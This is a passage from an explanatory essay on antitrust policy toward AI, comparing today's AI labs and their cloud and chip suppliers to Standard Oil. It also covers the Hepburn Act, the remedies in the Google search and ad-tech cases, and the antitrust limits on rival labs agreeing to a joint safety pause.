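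Other critics would split the industry in different places. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), a report for the AI Now Institute, Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West consider separation at several layers, including between cloud computing and model development. Google designs chips, rents out computing power and builds Gemini, so it could be split in more than one place. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law article, calls for "compute neutrality", with limits on supplier deals and, as a last resort, nationalizing the supply of computing power.

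Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), prefer advance regulation to lawsuits. They favour tools from the law of networks and utilities, such as separation and non-discrimination rules, along with public alternatives to private services. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff has to prove that a particular company broke the law, and the market may have changed by the time the case ends. Baer and Wheeler (2026), in *Too little, too late*, make the same complaint about antitrust enforcement in technology markets.

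The Standard Oil case supports critics who argue that antitrust suits are too slow, because Standard had already lost much of its dominance by the time the government won. But regulating in advance is also difficult, because legislators must agree to act and must decide which businesses are essential while the industry is still changing. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed structural separation for digital markets, but The American Prospect reports that the bills have lacked the momentum to pass.

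Some critics think existing law is enough to address concentration in AI. Tully (2025), in *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia, and Oracle are collaborating to build ‘Stargate’*, reported a Yale expert's view that the Stargate data center venture violates 135 years of antitrust law. The 135 years date from the Sherman Act of 1890, so the claim rests more on that statute than on the 1911 decision.

### Are cloud and chips the new railroads and pipelines?

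Frontier AI firms need computing power as refiners in the 1870s needed freight, and the comparison holds up well on the scarcity of the input. One of the cloud companies the FTC studied wrote that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained" by the computing resources available for training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

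Chips are scarce too. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia's Blackwell chip costs $6,400 to produce and sells for up to $40,000. The production cost presumably leaves out most of Nvidia's spending on research and software, so the gap overstates its profit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own chips, but when the FTC staff wrote, customers could only rent them through those companies' clouds.

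No cloud company has a market share close to Standard's 90%. The Open Markets Institute estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held two-thirds of global cloud capacity in 2025. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated their shares of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025 at about 29%, 20% and 13%. These figures cover all cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to who controls the chips that AI developers need.

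Defenders of the industry reply that cloud providers compete with one another. The AI firms' deals support this point, since Anthropic has taken investment from both Amazon and Google, and OpenAI has worked with Oracle as well as Microsoft. But the railroads competed too, and they tried to end that rivalry through the South Improvement Company. Competition among suppliers does not protect small customers if the suppliers agree to stop competing. Critics would need evidence of such an agreement, or of exclusive contracts with the same effect, and the FTC staff did not name collusion among cloud companies as a risk. Competition could also fade without an agreement. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in railroad history could let dominant firms absorb their rivals.

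Cloud companies' terms match Standard's discriminatory terms only partly. The discounts they give their partner developers look like Standard's rebates. According to The Nation, the Open Markets Institute also found that the big three used opaque pricing. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* lists other practices European regulators have found that tie customers to one cloud, including restrictions on moving data, high fees for taking it out, and bundles that link cloud services to office software. These practices can trap a customer, but they do not necessarily favour one AI developer over another, and none of them amounts to a drawback on rivals' purchases. Crane's question about Standard's rebates also applies to the cloud discounts. A developer that commits to billions of dollars in cloud spending may be cheaper to serve, and nobody can judge its discount without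 knowing the cloud company's costs.

The railroad comparison is also inexact because Standard held power as the railroads' customer, using its volume to extract favours from them, whereas today's critics of AI concentration mainly fear the power of suppliers. Pipelines are the closer match because Standard owned them and competed with the independent refiners who needed them.

Ownership links are clearer today than they were between Standard and the railroads in the 1870s, although Wu notes that Rockefeller later bought substantial stakes in railroads. The Open Markets Institute's February 2026 newsletter gives Google 14% of Anthropic and Microsoft 27% of OpenAI. A stake of this size gives a cloud company some reason to favour its partner, but less than full ownership would. Suppose a cloud company turns away a developer and loses $1 of profit on that customer. The table shows how much extra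 profit the developer it favours would have to make before the refusal paid off:

| Cloud company's stake in the favoured developer | Extra profit needed |
|---|---|
| 14% | $1 ÷ 0.14 = $7.14 |
| 27% | $1 ÷ 0.27 = $3.70 |
| 100% | $1.00 |

A growing partner also buys more computing power from its investor, and this circular spending lowers the first two figures. The incentive is still strongest where a cloud company competes through a model it owns outright, as Google does with Gemini. The case for separating cloud businesses from their owners' models is therefore stronger than the case against minority stakes.

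### The Hepburn Act

The Hepburn Act is probably a better precedent for the critics than the breakup. Congress passed it in June 1906, about five months before the government sued Standard, to strengthen federal regulation of the railroads. The Act also made interstate oil pipelines common carriers under the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, which meant their owners had to carry other companies' oil at reasonable, published rates.

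A separate provision, the commodities clause, dealt with railroads that competed against their own customers. From May 1908, it barred railroads from carrying across state lines most goods they had produced or owned, except timber and supplies they needed themselves. Its main target was railroads that owned coal mines and also served independent mines.

The Open Markets Institute's access rules resemble the pipeline provision, and its plan to divest cloud businesses resembles the commodities clause. Both provisions applied to a whole industry without requiring the government to prove monopolization. The 1911 decree covered one combination and did not systematically separate pipelines from refineries. Congress did not extend the commodities clause to pipelines either, so Standard could still ship its own oil through its own lines. A cloud computing rule modelled on the pipeline provision would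 make Google serve competing AI developers on fair terms but let it keep Gemini, while one modelled on the commodities clause would make it choose between Gemini and its cloud business.

The Act's history also shows how companies can get around such rules. Standard's pipeline companies fought the common carrier duty until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1914. Pipeline owners could still keep out small producers by demanding large minimum shipments, in some cases 100,000 barrels. A cloud provider could do much the same by requiring minimum spending commitments.

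The commodities clause also had a gap. In 1909 White, not yet chief justice, wrote an opinion that let a railroad carry a mining company's coal if the railroad owned only shares in the company and not the coal itself. Later decisions narrowed the gap. A modern separation law would have to specify from the start whether a 14% or 27% stake in an AI developer counts as owning it.

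## Where does the comparison fail, and could a court order such a breakup today?

Unless Congress passes a new separation law, anyone who wants to break up an AI company has to persuade a court, as the government did in 1911. The plaintiff would need to prove that the company has a monopoly, keeps it by excluding rivals, and should be split up as a result. The comparison with Standard Oil has problems at each step.

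### Several labs instead of one refiner

Standard had about 90% of American refining at its height, and no AI lab has a similar share of its market. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count four companies that could plausibly claim the world's best model at some point in the previous two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Google had money and data centers then, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

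Competition today could still give way to monopoly later. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two, and Narechania has argued that AI fits this description because training a model is expensive while answering a question is cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training matters only in relation to the size of the market. They use rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a leading model, $5 billion a year to run it and more than $10 billion in revenue. If two firms each trained such a model and shared the same customers, the costs would be:

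| | One firm | Two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Running the models | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Total | $6 billion | $7 billion |

One firm is still cheaper than two, so on these numbers AI meets the textbook definition of a natural monopoly. But the second firm adds only about 17% to the total cost, and the revenue easily covers it. The figures therefore support the narrower claim that rivals can afford to stay in the market. Even that claim depends on what counts as a fixed cost. The leading labs were losing money when Goldstein and Salib wrote, and they attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. If a lab has to keep spending at that rate to stay at the frontier, competing costs much more than one training run.

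Their better argument is that "fast followers" can match the leaders a few months later for much less money. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could run it. When such models are free, a leading lab can charge monopoly prices only for what they cannot yet do.

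More recently, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Falling prices would have been a weak defence in 1911, since oil became cheaper while Standard was taking over the industry. The changes of leader among AI firms are stronger evidence against the comparison, because no refiner overtook Standard in the decades when it dominated.

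Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a popular model will increase its lead by collecting more data from its users. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the approaches that worked. User data matters little for this, but it matters more when a chatbot competes with a search engine. The US government maintains that AI companies in that competition face the same data disadvantage as Google's older rivals.

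Critics of concentration can accept most of this and answer that the competing labs depend on the same few suppliers. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis and concede that those markets look substantially more concentrated. They suggest that Google's own chips are already challenging Nvidia. But Google also develops Gemini, so a lab that switches to Google's chips relies on a competitor. Rivalry among labs is a good reason not to break them up for monopolizing AI models, but it doesn't settle what to do about their suppliers.

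Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, thinks it is also too early to act against the suppliers. He sees the cloud partnerships as a sensible division of labour, in which platforms provide money and computing power and developers provide expertise. He argues that the deals make it easier for new firms to enter because developers usually work with several platforms. He adds that technology companies often lose their lead suddenly, as Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm did when smartphones changed. Google's search engine fits this pattern poorly. Its share of US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, and a court found that illegal contracts had helped keep it there.

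### Building a company and buying its rivals

Standard bought nearly all of its competitors in Cleveland and then many more elsewhere. Most AI labs grew by hiring researchers and training models with investors' money. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, courts distinguish exclusion from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historical accident", so a lab that won the whole market with a better model would have a good defence. Chief Justice White's presumption against Standard would not help the government much, since he based it on the fact that Standard had brought many companies under one owner.

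A company that built its own product can still break the law by how it protects it, as Google did in search. According to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google paid more than $26 billion a year to be the exclusive default search engine on phones and browsers. The trial judge found that these contracts closed off half the market and deprived rivals of the user data they needed to improve. An AI company could face a similar case if it used exclusive contracts to keep rivals from getting chips, cloud capacity or customers. The government would still have to prove monopoly power, and American courts have generally refused to find that several independent companies share a monopoly.

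Investments in AI labs raise a separate issue under the Clayton Act of 1914, which prohibits buying even a minority stake in a company if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. The law does not require a monopoly. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the chemical company du Pont had violated it through its 23% stake in General Motors, which had helped du Pont win GM's orders for paint and fabrics. A lower court let du Pont keep the shares and pass the voting rights to its own shareholders, but the Supreme Court rejected that remedy in 1961 and required du Pont to give up the stake.

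Du Pont was a supplier that owned part of its customer, as Google is to Anthropic and Microsoft is to OpenAI. The du Pont case is a closer precedent for these stakes than Standard Oil. The government would need evidence that a stake was steering business to the investor or otherwise reducing competition, which would be harder to show if the lab bought computing power from several cloud providers.

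### Applying the 1911 decree to Alphabet and to a single lab

The decree worked by cutting the share ties between companies that already existed. Alphabet, Google's parent, has a tie of that kind in its 14% stake in Anthropic, but it runs its model, cloud and chip businesses together within Google. The main clauses of the decree would have these effects:

| Clause | Alphabet | A lab organized as one company |
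|---|---|---|
| The parent may not vote its shares in the other companies or collect dividends on them | Alphabet loses any votes and dividends from Anthropic | No effect, because the lab does not hold its business through other companies |
| The parent may distribute the shares to its own shareholders in proportion | Someone who owns 10% of Alphabet receives 1.4% of Anthropic | Investors could distribute their stakes in the lab, but the lab stays whole |
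| The companies may not recombine, or reach the same result by agreement | Alphabet may not rebuild its influence over Anthropic by contract | No effect, because there are no separated companies to recombine |

A decree like the one in 1911 would end Alphabet's stake in Anthropic quite neatly but leave Gemini, the cloud business and the chips inside the company. To separate those, a court would have to create new companies and decide which data centers, engineers, software and contracts each one gets. The judges in 1911 did not have to do this because each Standard Oil subsidiary kept what it already owned.

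The split might also change less than its supporters hope. An independent Gemini company would still need computing power to train its models, and it would probably rent it from Google's cloud. A judge who read the decree as leniently as White did would allow this. Alphabet's shareholders would also own both companies at first.

A lab that is a single company is harder still to divide. A trial judge ordered Microsoft's breakup in 2000, but the appeals court overturned the order the next year and observed that most breakups had involved companies formed by mergers. It cited a 1953 case in which a judge refused to split the United Shoe Machinery company because it had one plant and one workforce. An AI lab resembles Microsoft and United Shoe much more than it resembles Standard.

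Software makes one part of a breakup easier, because a court could start two companies off with copies of the same model, which it could not do with a refinery. The copies would not remain an advantage for long if the cost of matching an older model really does halve every eight months, and the court could not copy the researchers or the chips.

### Two monopolies and no breakup

US judges have recently found two illegal monopolies at Google and declined to break up the company over either. In the search case, the government asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in 2025, applying the rule that a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. He found that Google's contracts had contributed significantly to its monopoly but were not the only cause, and that the link was too weak to justify a sale. He banned the contracts'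 exclusive terms but still allowed Google to pay to be the default search engine. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results.

Mehta wrote that the emergence of AI "changed the course of this case", because chatbots had become a possible threat to Google's search engine. He let AI companies benefit from the data-sharing order. He was also more willing to let Google keep paying for default placement, because AI companies had more money to compete with Google than earlier search rivals did.

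Both sides have appealed. Google disputes the finding of monopoly and parts of the remedy. The government's cross-appeal concerns only Mehta's refusal to ban the payments, so Google would keep Chrome even if the government won on every point. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the two sides asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026. (Crandall, Klein and Leslie, whose work on Standard Oil pulls in different directions, have all signed outside briefs in the appeal.)

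The government relies partly on another 1911 decision, *United States v. American Tobacco*, which the Supreme Court issued two weeks after *Standard Oil*. Under that ruling, a judge must first make the statute fully effective, then limit harm to the public, and only then consider private property. The Department of Justice argues that Mehta reversed this order when he rejected the payment ban out of concern for Google's business partners. If the appeals court agrees, a future judge would find it harder to refuse a breakup just because it would be disruptive.

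The second case concerned the technology that sells advertising space on websites. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, its advertising exchange, and eventually to give up the software that publishers use to manage their ads. Judge Leonie Brinkema refused in September 2026. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), which is critical of the ruling, gives several of her reasons. Brinkema thought a split would be too complex and that rules on data and compatibility could do the same job. She accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestiture for tying, or making customers take one product to get another. She also faulted the government for not securing a buyer.

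According to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, Judge Brinkema called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed" and warned that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long effort to dismantle the business. For six years, Google must instead make its tools work with competitors' products and stop favouring its own exchange; the government had asked for fifteen years. After the ruling, the Department of Justice (2026) said it was still considering its options, which left room for an appeal.

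Distributing shares, as in 1911, would have needed no buyer, but the software would have been just as hard to separate. The European Commission disagrees with Brinkema and thinks only a partial sale would fix the same conduct, according to Constantin (2026) in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

The US government has failed in all three of its recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In one of them, the case against Meta, the judge found no current monopoly. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

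Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, asked two specialists why the Google cases ended without a breakup. Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, accused the judges of cowardice for backing down after writing strong findings against Google. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust enforcer who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, put more of the blame on the government. He said enforcers had concentrated on proving the monopoly and had not recruited engineers who could show that a split was practical. He also wondered why separating the advertising software should take so long if Gemini is as good at rewriting code as Google claims.

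The evidence from the advertising case favours Kshirsagar. According to Google's brief, the government's lead technical expert testified that Google's engineers understood the products better than he did. The brief also says that the government's lead economist, in answer to the judge, said divestiture would be unnecessary if conduct rules were well designed and enforced. Google chose which testimony to quote, but a judge could hardly ignore it. Lynn agreed with much of Kshirsagar's criticism and thought the change of administration had disrupted the government's preparation. Montoya gives some support to Lynn's complaint about the judges, reporting that Brinkema played down evidence that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair tactic with another.

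Standard Oil and Google also broke the law in different ways. In 1911 the combination of companies was itself the violation, so dissolving it was the obvious remedy. Google broke the law through contracts, tying and auction rules, which a judge can prohibit without splitting the company. A plaintiff who wants to break up an AI company would therefore do best to show that a particular acquisition or shareholding was illegal. If the plaintiff proved that a cloud contract was unfair, the court would more likely order the company to change the contract.

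### Could rival labs agree to a safety pause?

Antitrust law also limits what separate AI companies can do together. A lawsuit in September 2026 alleged that AI labs had made a pact to slow down development. Labs have asked for an exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration replied that they were "moat-digging", or trying to protect their lead from competitors.

Without an exemption, a joint pause would be risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between competitors, and a promise not to train more powerful models limits what the labs produce. Courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Even if a judge applied the rule of reason, safety alone would probably not justify the pause, because courts judge whether a restraint is reasonable by its effect on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers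 that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that defendants cannot use the rule of reason to argue that competition itself is harmful.

Labs could share information about security flaws or develop common tests with less antitrust risk, as long as each one still decided for itself what to train and sell. Any lab can also pause on its own. If Congress required a pause, the labs would not need a private agreement.

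Whether a pause would protect the leading labs from competition depends on who has to stop. If only the leading labs stopped, fast followers could catch up within months, so the leaders would be giving up their advantage. A pause that applied to everyone would preserve the leaders' position, and the administration's suspicion makes more sense in that case.

A breakup could make this kind of coordination harder. With four labs, six pairs must trust each other to keep a promise. If a court split each lab in two, there would be eight labs and 28 pairs. Managers who could have stopped a dangerous project on their own might then need an agreement with a competitor, and a decree modelled on the 1911 one would restrict agreements among the successors. Separating cloud companies from model developers would cause fewer problems, because it need not increase the number of labs. A cloud company with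 no model of its own would also have less reason to favour one developer if the government asked it to enforce limits on training.
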